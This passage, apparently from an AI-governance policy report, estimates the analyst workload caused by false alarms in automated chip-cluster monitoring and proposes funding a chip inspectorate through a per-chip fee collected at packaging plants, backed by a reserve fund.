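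Automated monitoring can also create work. Kimpson's small test implies 11,000 false alarms an hour for a 100,000-chip cluster. If an analyst needed ten minutes to dismiss each one, about 1,800 analysts would have to be on duty at all times. The inspectorate would need a much lower false-alarm rate, or a second automated check that dismissed nearly all the alarms, before it could use such a system widely.

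### Paying through a fee on new chips

A fee on each new chip could make the inspectorate less dependent on government dues. Covering its whole budget would take a fee of $58 per chip in the low case, with 5 million new chips, and $447 in the high case, with 10 million. That is between 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the price of a $31,000 chip.

Packaging plants could collect the fee before a chip enters the register, so the inspectorate would have only a few companies to bill. A government could still order its companies to stop paying, but their chips would then be unregistered and barred from declared data centers. Income would also fall if chip sales dropped, while inspectors would still have millions of older chips to check. The inspectorate should therefore build up a reserve to cover at least a year of inspections.
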